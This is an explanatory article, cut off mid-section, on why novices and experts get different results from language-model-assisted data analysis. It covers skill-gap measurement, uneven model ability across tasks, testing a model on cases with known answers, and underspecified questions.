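# Uneven language-model ability and user skill: why novices and experts get different results from LLM-assisted analysis

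## Data analysis with a language model, and how a skill gap is measured

Data analysis means using a set of records to reach an answer that someone can rely on. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more and more people have done this with a language model. They describe what they want in ordinary sentences, and the software writes the code, often runs it, and explains the result. Someone who has never programmed can now produce a chart or a statistical model in minutes. But some people get better results than others from the same software, partly because the results still depend on what a person asks for, notices and corrects. Researchers have been studying whether the software narrows or widens the gap between beginners and specialists.

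Here, a novice is someone with little skill at a task, and an expert is someone with a lot. These labels depend on the task, so an accountant can be an expert at reading a ledger and a novice at fitting a statistical model to it.

### Models, prompts, context windows and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and it acquires a good deal of factual knowledge as a side effect of learning to predict. The text a user supplies is called the prompt, which may be a single line or several pages with a file attached.

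Anthropic's beginner lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* lists three sources for a model's answer, which are its training, what the user has put into the conversation, and what the model looks up. A user's private records can normally reach the model only through the conversation or a lookup. A model trained on thousands of sales tables may still have no information about the user's table, and it can then easily produce a column name that sounds right but does not exist.

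The context window is all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the training data. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Current Claude models can hold up to a million tokens, roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Earlier messages, documents, images and the results of running code all take up room, so a long analysis can fill the window even when the user has typed little. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills. Near the limit, some products replace the conversation so far with a summary, which can lose details such as an instruction in the first message to leave out refunded orders.

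An agent is a language model that takes several actions in a row to complete a task. The model generates code, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the context window, and the model then generates the next step.

Much LLM-assisted analysis now happens in a notebook, a document made up of separate cells of code and text. Each code cell runs on its own and shows its output (a table, a chart, an error message) underneath. A running program called the kernel keeps the loaded data in memory. With a plain chat assistant, the user pastes in some rows, copies the code out, runs it elsewhere and pastes any error back, although many chat products can also run code on an uploaded file. A notebook assistant works on the document itself. According to *Agentic Notebook in CoCo Desktop*, the data company Snowflake's guide to its own agent, the agent first makes sure that a kernel is available,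 then drafts or changes cells, runs them and uses the results to plan its next step. The user can keep or undo each edit. Google Cloud's *Use the Data Science Agent* describes a similar choice between accepting the suggested code, accepting and running it, or cancelling.

An assistant working inside a notebook may still lack information it needs. Microsoft's *Work with Jupyter notebooks using AI in VS Code* tells users to attach a variable or a cell's output to the prompt when the request depends on it.

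A scrolling chat may also make analysis harder because the state of the analysis disappears off the top of the screen. *The Keyhole Effect* (Reddy, 2026) expresses the resulting overload as O = max(0, m − v − W), where m is the number of things an analyst has to keep track of (filters, time periods, charts, competing explanations), v is the number visible at once, and W is the capacity of working memory, about four items under load. With eight things to track and one visible, the overload is 3. A side panel that makes four visible reduces it to zero. These numbers are illustrative and have not yet been tested experimentally. A fuller version of the formula lets W vary with expertise, since experts group several items into one familiar pattern. If that is right, the same chat window burdens a novice more than an expert. Reddy thinks chat suits the beginning and end of an analysis, when analysts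 state what they want and pull results together, but is poorly suited to the exploring and comparing in between.

### The stages of an analysis

Suppose the manager of a group of clinics wants to know whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments, and has a table with one row per appointment.

The first stage is to turn "Do reminders work?" into a question that a table can answer, such as whether patients who received a reminder missed a smaller share of their appointments than comparable patients who did not. The analyst then cleans the data, because the status column contains "no-show", "No show" and "NS", some rows appear twice, and some ages are missing. During exploration, the analyst counts and plots the data to find patterns and oddities, such as a peak on Mondays or a clinic with no missed appointments. Modelling means fitting a statistical or predictive model, here to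 estimate the difference that reminders make among patients of similar age and history. Interpretation means using the estimate to answer the manager's question and stating the limits of that answer.

Analysis can also be divided differently. The survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), for example, uses six stages. The order of the stages also varies. Google Cloud lists exploration before cleaning, which is reasonable because people usually find missing values by looking at the data. An analyst who discovers during modelling that a clinic recorded cancellations as attended visits goes back to cleaning.

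### Four steps within each stage

At every stage the user forms an intent, expresses it, understands the output, and assesses it. These four steps derive from work on interface design. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) described two gulfs between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the actions the machine accepts, and the gulf of evaluation lies between what the machine displays and what the person needs to know. He divided bridging these gulfs into seven stages: establishing a goal, forming an intention, specifying the actions, executing them, perceiving the system's state, interpreting it, and evaluating it against the goal. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026) condensed these stages into the four steps for a classroom study of data analysis.

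For the clinics, the steps might look like this:

| Stage | Form an intent | Express it | Understand the output | Assess it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Find out whether reminders reduce missed appointments | Give the table, the period and the meaning of "missed" | Read the plan that the model proposes | Decide whether the plan would settle the manager's question |
| Cleaning | Get one label for each status | Name the column and the spellings to merge | See which rows changed, and how many | Compare the totals with the clinics' own counts |
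| Exploration | See how missed appointments vary by weekday | Ask for a rate per weekday, since busy days have higher counts | Read the axes and the group sizes | Check whether public holidays explain the Monday peak |
| Modelling | Compare similar patients with and without reminders | List what to hold equal, such as age and past attendance | Read the estimate and its margin of error | Look for other ways in which the two groups differ |
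| Interpretation | Decide what to tell the manager | Ask for a draft that stays within the estimates | Trace each claim to a number | Remove claims of cause that the data cannot support |

Norman called his stages an approximation of how the mind works, and noted that people skip some, repeat others and take them out of order. For example, the cycle can start from the output when someone sees an alarming chart and only then forms an intent.

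Language models have changed which steps are hard. In ordinary software, users usually know what they want to do but have trouble finding the right menu. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that a model removes most of the work of specifying actions but still leaves the user to form the intention. A user may not know what the task should be, how to instruct the model, or what a good output would look like. They suggest that the gulf of evaluation may even widen, because the same request can produce different outputs. Research on interactive charts had already encountered part of this problem. *A Multiliteracy Model for Interactive Visualization Literacy* (2026) takes up an earlier proposal for a third gulf, the difficulty of forming a goal at all. If these theoretical arguments hold, language models remove one large obstacle for people who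 cannot code, but those people must still know what to ask and recognise a wrong answer.

### Three kinds of skill

"Expert" can mean at least three things in this research, and studies often mix them.

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject the data describe. The clinic manager knows that a cancellation an hour beforehand leaves an empty slot, and so may want to count it as a missed appointment. Technical experience is practice in programming, statistics and data tools. It makes someone suspicious when joining two tables doubles the number of appointments. Experience with language models includes habits such as giving the exact column names, or starting a new conversation when the old one has grown long and muddled.

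One person can have any of these without the others, so a study's result can depend on which one it measures. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), an education study, participants' prior grades made no detectable difference to how much they gained from access to a model, but novices who lacked skill at getting useful help from the model gained substantially less.

The skills are harder to separate than to define, because people who have one tend to have the others. Ma and colleagues combined programming and data-science knowledge after finding that their students' answers on the two were correlated. They also used "domain" to mean data science itself, whereas other studies use it to mean medicine or accounting. It therefore helps to check what each study measured before comparing two findings about experts.

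### Measuring the gap

The novice-expert gap is the difference between the two groups' average results on the same task under the same conditions:

G = E − N

where E is the experts' average score and N the novices'. Let G0 be the gap when nobody has the model and G1 the gap when everybody has it. A little rearranging gives

G1 − G0 = (E1 − E0) − (N1 − N0)

so the change in the gap is the experts' gain minus the novices' gain. The gap narrows when novices gain more points than experts, and widens when they gain fewer.

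Two invented cases, scored out of 100, show how differently this can go:

| | Novices | Experts | G0 | G1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First case | 40 → 75 | 80 → 90 | 40 | 15 |
| Second case | 40 → 50 | 80 → 95 | 40 | 45 |

In the first case, novices gain 35 points and experts gain 10, so the gap falls from 40 points to 15. In the second, novices gain 10 and experts gain 15, so the gap widens by 5 points even though the model helped the novices. Showing that novices improved is therefore not enough to show that they caught up with experts.

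Reporting gains as percentages can also cause confusion, because relative gains and the gap in points measure different things. In the second case, the novices' score rises by 25 percent and the experts' by just under 19 percent, so it is accurate to say both that the novices gained more in relative terms and that the gap in points grew.

AI narrows the skill gap in some of the studies collected in *Verified, not generated* (2026) and widens it in others, so a trial needs both G0 and G1. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment that randomized access to AI and compared people with more and less education. The gap between them shrank a great deal with AI but did not disappear, partly because the more educated group used the tool somewhat more effectively. Education is only a stand-in for expertise at a task, but the experiment correctly compares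 the gap with AI to the gap without it.

It is also demanding because it needs four averages, each with its own error. If each of the four groups has 25 different people and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of G1 − G0 is 6 points. A trial of that size would easily detect the 25-point narrowing in the first case but could not distinguish the 5-point widening in the second from chance.

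#### A ceiling on the score

A test with a maximum score cannot measure performance above that score. If experts using the model would score 130 and novices 95 on a scale with no upper limit, the experts would score only 100 on a test capped at 100, and the measured gap would be 5 points instead of 35.

A ceiling can affect results well before the average score reaches it. Experts who begin at 80 have 20 points left to gain and novices who begin at 40 have 60, so an easy enough test will narrow the gap almost by itself. An average of 90 can also hide the problem, for instance if two thirds of the group have full marks and the rest have 70. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, used simulations to study how ceilings, and floors at the bottom of a scale, affect estimated group differences and the usual tests for them. Floors can make a gap seem to appear rather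 than narrow, because if a task is so hard that nobody can do it unaided, G0 is close to zero and the model appears to have created any later difference.

Strong models make ceiling effects more likely. If a model alone scores 98 and both groups hand in its output unchanged, G1 is zero. The gap has really closed on that task, but the score doesn't measure the gap on a harder task, where users have to notice that the output is wrong. Researchers can check for a ceiling effect by reporting how many people reached the maximum score and what the model scores without a user.

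#### Assisted novices against unassisted experts

The other mistake is to give the model only to the novices and compare them with experts who work without it. That comparison gives E0 − N1, which is smaller than G1 by the amount the experts would have gained from the model.

In the first case, the mistaken comparison gives a gap of 80 − 75 = 5, so the novices seem to have almost caught up, but the gap when both groups use the model is 15. The second case is worse, because the comparison gives 80 − 50 = 30, which looks like an improvement on the original gap of 40, when the gap has grown to 45. The mistake always understates the gap if the model helps experts.

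E0 − N1 is useful to a clinic deciding whether a novice with a model could take over work that an expert used to do unaided. If the clinic's experts already use the model, the relevant figure is G1.

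## Deciding which parts of an analysis to give the model

A clinic manager with a table of appointments can give a language model all of the analysis, some of it, or none. The manager could decide what counts as a missed appointment and have the model clean the status column, or could have the model propose the question and then do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet. The best division depends on which tasks the model does reliably, and its reliability varies a good deal between tasks that look about equally hard. Researchers call this jaggedness, meaning that a model's ability is uneven across tasks compared with the human pattern of ability.

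People's abilities are uneven too, but in familiar ways. Someone who can explain a regression can almost certainly count the rows of a table, so nobody checks the count. If a model explained the regression well but miscounted the rows, a user who judged it as they would a person would have no reason to check.

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) trace this observation to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning took computers relatively little computation while low-level perception took a great deal. Moravec's paradox, as people now call it, is that tasks humans find effortless can be hard for a machine.

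### The experiment that named the jagged frontier

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) describe in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The working paper appeared in September 2023 and *Organization Science* published the article in March 2026, but the experiment used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023. The results are therefore out of date as a measure of what models can do, but they are still among the best evidence of what happens to skilled people when a model is good at one part of their job and bad at another.

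The researchers split the consultants into two arms and had everyone start with a task without AI. They then randomly assigned people within each arm to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short overview of how to write prompts.

The 385 people in one arm had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch in 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release. In pretests, GPT-4 had produced good material for this task from simple prompts. On a scale of 1 to 10, human graders gave the work an average of 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with both GPT-4 and the overview. The consultants with GPT-4 also completed about 12 percent more of the steps and worked about 25 percent faster.

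The other 373 people had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the numbers meant, and GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when the researchers gave it the instructions and all the material. Here the results reversed:

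| | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 19 percentage points across the two AI groups. The participants were doing a familiar kind of work, their bonuses were partly at stake, and they were free to ignore the model.

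The graders who scored coherence, shown in the last column, did not know the right answer and judged only how clear and persuasive the argument was. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong ones written without it, which put them above the average *correct* recommendation from the unaided group. The assignment combined a task GPT-4 did well, writing a persuasive case, with one it did badly, finding the right brand. Part of the danger is that a reader who took good prose as a sign of good analysis would have picked the wrong reports.

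The prompting overview did not teach people when to leave the model out. It helped a little in the shoe task but seems to have made results worse in the brand case, although the difference between the two AI groups there is statistically weak (p = 0.08). Perhaps people who had just learned to use the tool well used it more readily.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also report that the weaker consultants gained most on the shoe task. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, puts the improvement at 31 percent for the bottom half and 11 percent for the top half. Some of this apparent narrowing of the gap is probably regression to the mean. The comparison sorts the AI users by their score on an unaided first task, then measures how much they improved on an assisted second one. People who did badly on the first task partly through bad luck tend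 to do better on the next with or without a model. Splitting the unaided control group in the same way would show how much of the narrowing this explains.

Another limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the study had only one task outside the frontier, and they developed it through several rounds of pretests so that GPT-4 would struggle. The 19 points therefore measure the damage when a model is wrong about this one case, not how often a consultant meets such a case. A newer model may well read the interview notes correctly, since, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues write, "any given task may move inside with the release of a new model."

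### Putting a number on unevenness

In the consulting experiment the frontier separates tasks on which people did better with AI from tasks on which they did worse, so it describes a person and a model together. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a measure for the model alone. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ. This gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below people. They then clip it:

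z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

Setting C = 3 clips performance on each task to within three standard deviations of the human average. Without clipping, a single task at which computers are vastly better than humans, such as multiplying long numbers, would outweigh all the others.

The set of clipped scores is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is their standard deviation:

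J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

where N is the number of tasks and z̄′ the mean of the clipped scores. A model that is two standard deviations worse than people at everything has J = 0, as does a model that is two standard deviations better at everything.

Their worked example has two tasks, a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). On the competition the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so z = (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On the puzzles people averaged 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model's 41 percent gives z = −1.02. The mean of the two is 0.49, each score is about 1.50 away from it, and so J = 1.50. The same sums for the next model give:

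| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Mean | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration of the method. It can't show that models are becoming less jagged, because with two tasks J is half the distance between the two scores, so it depends entirely on which pair someone picked. If there were a third task on which both models scored −2, J would be 1.70 for the older model and 1.76 for the newer one, and the newer model would look slightly *more* jagged.

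The tests also have ceilings. The mathematics competition has 15 questions, so the highest possible z-score is 2.50, and Gemini 3 Pro had nearly reached it. Its mathematics score can barely rise further, so progress on the puzzles narrows the gap between the two scores almost automatically. A model with full marks on both tests would still have J = 0.47, because full marks on the puzzles are only 1.57 standard deviations above the human average. The two human averages also come from different groups, since people who enter the competition are already strong mathematicians.

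The profile is more useful than the index for deciding what to delegate. A model that is excellent at cleaning and poor at interpretation can have the same J as one with the opposite pattern, but a clinic would want to give cleaning to the first and interpretation to the second. Morris and colleagues suggest building profiles from cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, from practical skills such as coding, or from the tasks people use models for. Practical skills are the easiest for users to interpret, but there are thousands of them and no standard short list. Morris and colleagues also suggest comparing the profile from benchmarks with the one users experience, since poor prompting or an awkward interface can keep people from getting the results a model is capable of.

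### When a benchmark flatters the model

Even an accurate profile of a model's abilities has to be compared with the tasks a particular organisation does. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models the gap between a model's benchmark performance and its performance in use. A benchmark scores a model on one mixture of tasks, but each organisation has its own. The loss in use exceeds the benchmark's loss exactly when the tasks the organisation uses most are those the model handles worst.

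In its simplest form this is a matter of weighted averages. Let Lᵢ be the model's error rate on task i, bᵢ that task's share of the benchmark and wᵢ its share of the organisation's work. Then

loss in use − benchmark loss = Σ (wᵢ − bᵢ) Lᵢ

Each term is the extra weight the organisation puts on a task, multiplied by how badly the model does it. Here is an invented case with two teams that use the same model:

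| Task | Error rate | Share of benchmark | Share of billing office's work | Share of planning team's work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaning and joining tables | 4% | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Counts and charts | 2% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Fitting a model | 10% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Explaining why a figure changed | 30% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| **Average error rate** | | **7.0%** | **4.8%** | **17.8%** |

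The benchmark score of 7 percent is correct, but it doesn't match either team's error rate. The planning team would meet an error about once in six tasks. If the vendor halved the error rate for explanations, the benchmark loss would drop by 1.5 points and the planning team's by 7.5, so the improvement should matter far more to the team than one would expect from the benchmark score. Gans therefore asks providers to report results by category of task, so that each organisation can apply its own weights. To do that, an organisation has to know how its work divides among the categories, and few have counted.

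An earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), examines what a user gains by knowing where the model's weak spots are. It pictures tasks as points along a bridge. The pylons are things the model gets right, and the model has to interpolate between them, so the planks sag most in the middle of long spans. Suppose spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate. The average span is 5 metres, but 80 percent of the bridge's length is in the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A user who can accept an average of at most 6 metres would cross after seeing the 5-metre figure, but should refuse because the average they would experience is 6.8 metres.

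Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is safer, but 80 percent of the walk is still on the long spans. In this model, scaling up training reduces errors but doesn't spread them more evenly.

The paper's formulas also give a rough value for each way of using the tool. When the user's limit is 6 metres, a task on a span of X metres is worth 1 − X/6 on average, and not using the model is worth 0. Short spans are then worth 0.67 and long ones −0.33.

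- Someone who uses the model for everything gets 0.2 × 0.67 − 0.8 × 0.33 = −0.13 per task.
- Someone who can tell the short spans from the long ones, and stays off the long ones, gets 0.2 × 0.67 = +0.13.

The model is the same in both cases, so all of the difference comes from the second user's knowledge of where it works. This is one plausible reason why people of different skill would get different results from it. Gans adds that this knowledge matters less once the model is good enough to use without it, and that acquiring it by trial and error is slow when there are many kinds of task.

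### Who can predict the failures

Most people judge what a model can do by asking it a few questions and generalising from its answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make these generalisations. They asked people recruited online to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, and the survey collected 18,972 such judgments.

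For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their expectations. When they did, the revisions were regular enough for BERT, a small language model from 2018, to learn to predict them from the text of the two questions. BERT's predictions suggest that people revise more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one. People also seem to take difficulty into account as they would when judging a person. A right answer to an easy question hardly changes their expectations for a hard one, but a wrong answer to an easy question lowers them.

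Vafa and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how this goes wrong. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The second model is more capable, but its user has seen it solve the hardest problems and so reasonably gives it all three kinds. If the three kinds are equally common, a third of its answers are wrong, while the user of the weaker model asks only for arithmetic and gets no wrong answers.

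To see whether real models had this problem, the researchers used BERT as a stand-in for human beliefs and compared its expectations with the actual answers of eight models. For each question they scored

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not, b is the believed chance of a correct answer, and α is how much more an unjustified trust costs than a missed opportunity. With the two equally costly, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. With α at 99, which fits a user who wants to be 99 percent sure, it had the worst, at 0.379.

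The best score at that setting was only 0.392, so the eight models hardly differ, although the reversal has had a lot of attention. The low scores are more worrying. When α is that large, the score is close to the average doubt people have about wrong answers. A score near 0.38 means that, on questions a model would get wrong, the simulated person still put its chance of being right at a little over 60 percent. This was roughly true of every model, weak or strong.

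All eight models are now old, and the participants were members of the public judging from a single example. The survey did not compare novices with experts. More practice might help people judge what a model can do, though consultants in one experiment, covered in a later section, became worse at predicting what ChatGPT could solve.

A user who delegates only easy tasks may still get wrong answers. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested several families of models and found that questions people found easy were, on the whole, easier for the models too. But even as developers made models larger and trained them to follow instructions, there was no range of easy questions on which a user could count on error-free answers. The larger models also declined to answer less often. Where an early model might have avoided a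 question, a later one tended to give a plausible wrong answer, and people checking the answers often missed the mistakes. The specific errors are from models from 2024 and before, but the finding is a reason to test present-day models on easy tasks as well as hard ones.

People predict these failures badly from a few conversations, but the failures are predictable in principle. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (circulated from March 2025, published in *Nature* in April 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues predict them from the content of the task. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge a question requires. Language models applied the rubrics to thousands of benchmark questions, and the researchers checked the ratings against human ones. They then trained a separate predictor, called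 an assessor, on one model's record of successes and failures. Given the ratings of a new question, the assessor estimates the chance that the model will get it right.

The simplest version of such a predictor is a logistic curve. If a model has ability a on some scale and a task demands level d, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

where k sets how steeply success falls off. With invented values of a = 3.5 and k = 2, the chance is 95 percent for a task at level 2, 50 percent at 3.5 and 5 percent at level 5. With many scales, one high demand can sink a task that is otherwise undemanding.

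This is a fairly natural explanation of jaggedness. Joining two tables and explaining a peak in missed appointments may each take a clinic manager ten minutes, and so feel equally hard. But joining the tables requires following rules, while explaining the peak may depend on knowing that a bus route closed in March. People judge a task's difficulty by its combined demands, and someone who works at the clinic can use the local knowledge without effort. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same method for general readers, adds that ordinary benchmark scores neither explain failures nor reliably predict results on new tasks.

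An assessor needs a record of the particular model's results, so a new model requires a new record. The assessor's output is a probability, so even a perfect assessor could leave a user knowing that a model will fail one time in ten but not which time. *Beyond accuracy*, a medical-education study from July 2026, ran twelve models three times each on the same assessment work. Several made no errors when they completed the job but failed to complete it in at least one run. Someone who had tried one of those models only once, in a run it completed, would have ranked it among the best.

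### How uneven models are in late 2026

Models no longer fail in many of the ways that made jaggedness famous, so a list of those failures would soon mislead readers. The most recent broad evidence is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results as of 20 November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

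Models do less well where the answer is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this lag may be temporary.

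A reasonable explanation for the pattern is that developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and is easiest where software can check them automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify as it has in programming and mathematics. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, whom Dell’Acqua and colleagues quote, likewise expects ability to spike around domains where answers can be verified.

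A 27-hour horizon also gives a user limited reassurance, because the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. METR does not report a horizon at 99 percent reliability, which would require many more tasks than it has. METR's guide to the measure, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work. In METR's earlier research, its agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

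There is less evidence about data analysis in particular. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found scores of 60 to 90 percent in evaluations of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, but it covers models up to about March 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared. Two of the benchmarks it lists are close to data analysis: MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, and Finance Agent, which tests research on companies' finances. Competition entrants start with a question, a dataset and a scoring rule, so a competition can test modelling thoroughly but not whether a model would have chosen a sensible question or explained the result honestly to a manager. An experiment on agent skills, discussed later, does provide pass rates for the separate stages of data science.

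A narrower test, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* from September 2026, shows that ability can be uneven even when the average is excellent. The models came close to full marks on multiple-choice questions, and their remaining errors were mostly in questions on changing scientific knowledge and Bayesian reasoning (updating a probability in light of new evidence). On the hardest questions, models from different companies often gave the same wrong answer, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems.

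These results suggest giving a current model the cleaning, the charts and most of the modelling code, while controlling the question and the interpretation more closely. This advice is partly an inference, since METR's judgment tasks come from AI research rather than clinics or accounts departments. It may also become outdated. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to persist, but they acknowledge that it could be temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system might remove its own weak spots.

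### Trying the model on cases with known answers

A general pattern is a starting guess about any particular model and any particular organisation's records. The surest way to improve on it is to give the model work whose correct result is already known, one stage at a time. For the clinics, a set of tests might start like this:

| Stage | Test case | What counts as a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | The vague request that began a finished project | The plan compares similar patients and settles what "missed" means |
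| Cleaning | A clean table with 37 duplicate rows and three spellings of "no-show" added | Row counts and totals match the clean original |
| Exploration | A table in which one clinic has stopped recording missed appointments | The model points out that clinic |
| Modelling | Simulated patients for whom reminders cut missed appointments by 5 points | The margin of error around the estimate includes 5 |
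| Interpretation | Correct results, plus a staff note that one clinic logged cancellations as attended | The draft takes account of the note |

The last case has the same structure as the consultants' brand problem, where the numbers looked complete but a document changed their meaning. Simulated data are useful for modelling because the analyst sets the true effect of reminders, which nobody knows for real patients. Several simulated tables are better than one, because even a correct 95 percent margin of error misses the true value one time in twenty.

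Each test should begin from a correct version of the stage before. Otherwise a cleaning error will look like a modelling failure, and the manager will take the wrong task away from the model. Testing the whole sequence is also worthwhile because small error rates accumulate. If a model gets each of five stages right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the whole analysis correctly about 77 percent of the time.

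A few successes are weaker evidence of a model's reliability than people tend to think. If a model passes all n independent cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That is 26 percent after 10 passes, 14 percent after 20 and just under 10 percent after 30. Running one case ten times does not count as ten cases, although a few repeats are needed to detect whether the model's results vary on the same case.

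How many passes are enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and 15 minutes with the model, including checking, and an error that gets past the check takes five hours to fix. The model saves 45 minutes each time and an missed error loses 300, so the model is worth using if fewer than 15 percent of its results contain a missed error. Twenty clean passes are just about enough to establish this. If a missed error would take fifty hours to fix, the limit is 1.5 percent. No test set of a practical size can establish that, so the person has to keep doing the task by hand or check the model's results far more thoroughly.

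The manager can then weight the results by how often each task comes up, as in the example of the billing office and the planning team.

Novices can't easily build these test cases, because knowing the right answers and thinking of the trap in the staff note take domain expertise and technical experience that they lack. But an expert has to build the cases only once. A novice can then run them and compare the results with the answer sheet, and can reuse an experienced colleague's finished projects in the same way.

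The clinic should repeat the tests whenever the model changes, because an update can make the model reliable at a task the clinic had kept for itself or introduce an error in a task that used to be safe to give it. For a fair comparison, the clinic should keep the old cases unchanged and keep the answers off the public internet, where they could end up in the next model's training data. Once a model passes every case, the set can no longer detect improvement, and the clinic should add harder cases, preferably taken from mistakes that people found in real work.

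## Stating the question so that the model answers the right one

A model can carry out every stage of an analysis correctly and still answer a question that the user did not mean to ask. This usually happens because the request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open choices that change the answer. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe the problem from a software developer's perspective, where a prompt omits an essential requirement and so allows several valid but inconsistent behaviours. Almost every request leaves something unsaid, and this is mostly harmless unless several readings fit, the model picks one without mentioning it, and the user doesn't know that there was a choice.

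### Seven records and five averages

Suppose the owner of a small online shop uploads the June records and asks, "What was the average order in June?" The file has seven rows: 20, 20, 30, 50, 400, −50 and a blank. The second 20 is a duplicate, the 400 is a bulk order from a company, and the −50 is a refund.

| Reading of the question | Calculation | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of the amounts as recorded | 470 / 6 | 78.3 |
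| Mean with the blank as zero | 470 / 7 | 67.1 |
| Mean without the duplicate | 450 / 5 | 90 |
| Mean without the duplicate and the refund | 500 / 4 | 125 |
| Median of those last four orders | halfway between 30 and 50 | 40 |

The arithmetic is right in all five rows. A model that runs the most obvious line of code will probably report 78.3, because common data tools skip blanks when they take a mean. The owner would not learn from that reply that 40 and 125 were also possible.

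A few facts about the shop settle most of the choices. If both 20s have the same order number, one should be removed, but if two customers bought the same mug, both stay. If the refund cancelled the order for 50, both that order and the refund should be removed, and the mean of the remaining 20, 30 and 400 is 150. If the refund was for something bought in May, only the refund should be removed, and the mean is 125. The blank could be an abandoned basket, which is not an order, a sale whose amount the system lost, or a free replacement. If the shop counts a free replacement as an order worth zero, the mean drops from 125 to 100.

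Whether the owner needs the mean or the median depends on what the number is for. An owner forecasting income needs the mean, because multiplying it by the expected number of orders gives the expected total. For setting a free-delivery threshold, the median of 40 is a better guide to what a typical customer spends, because a single company's purchase of 400 raises the mean to about three times that. An owner who handles bulk sales separately would leave out that purchase as well, and get a mean of 33.3.

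The model could look up some of these facts, such as the order numbers, if the file includes them, but the owner's purpose is probably not in any file. An owner who knows that nearly everyone spends 50 or less might also doubt an average of 78.3, while a temporary assistant who started last week would probably pass it on.

### How well models guess what the user left out

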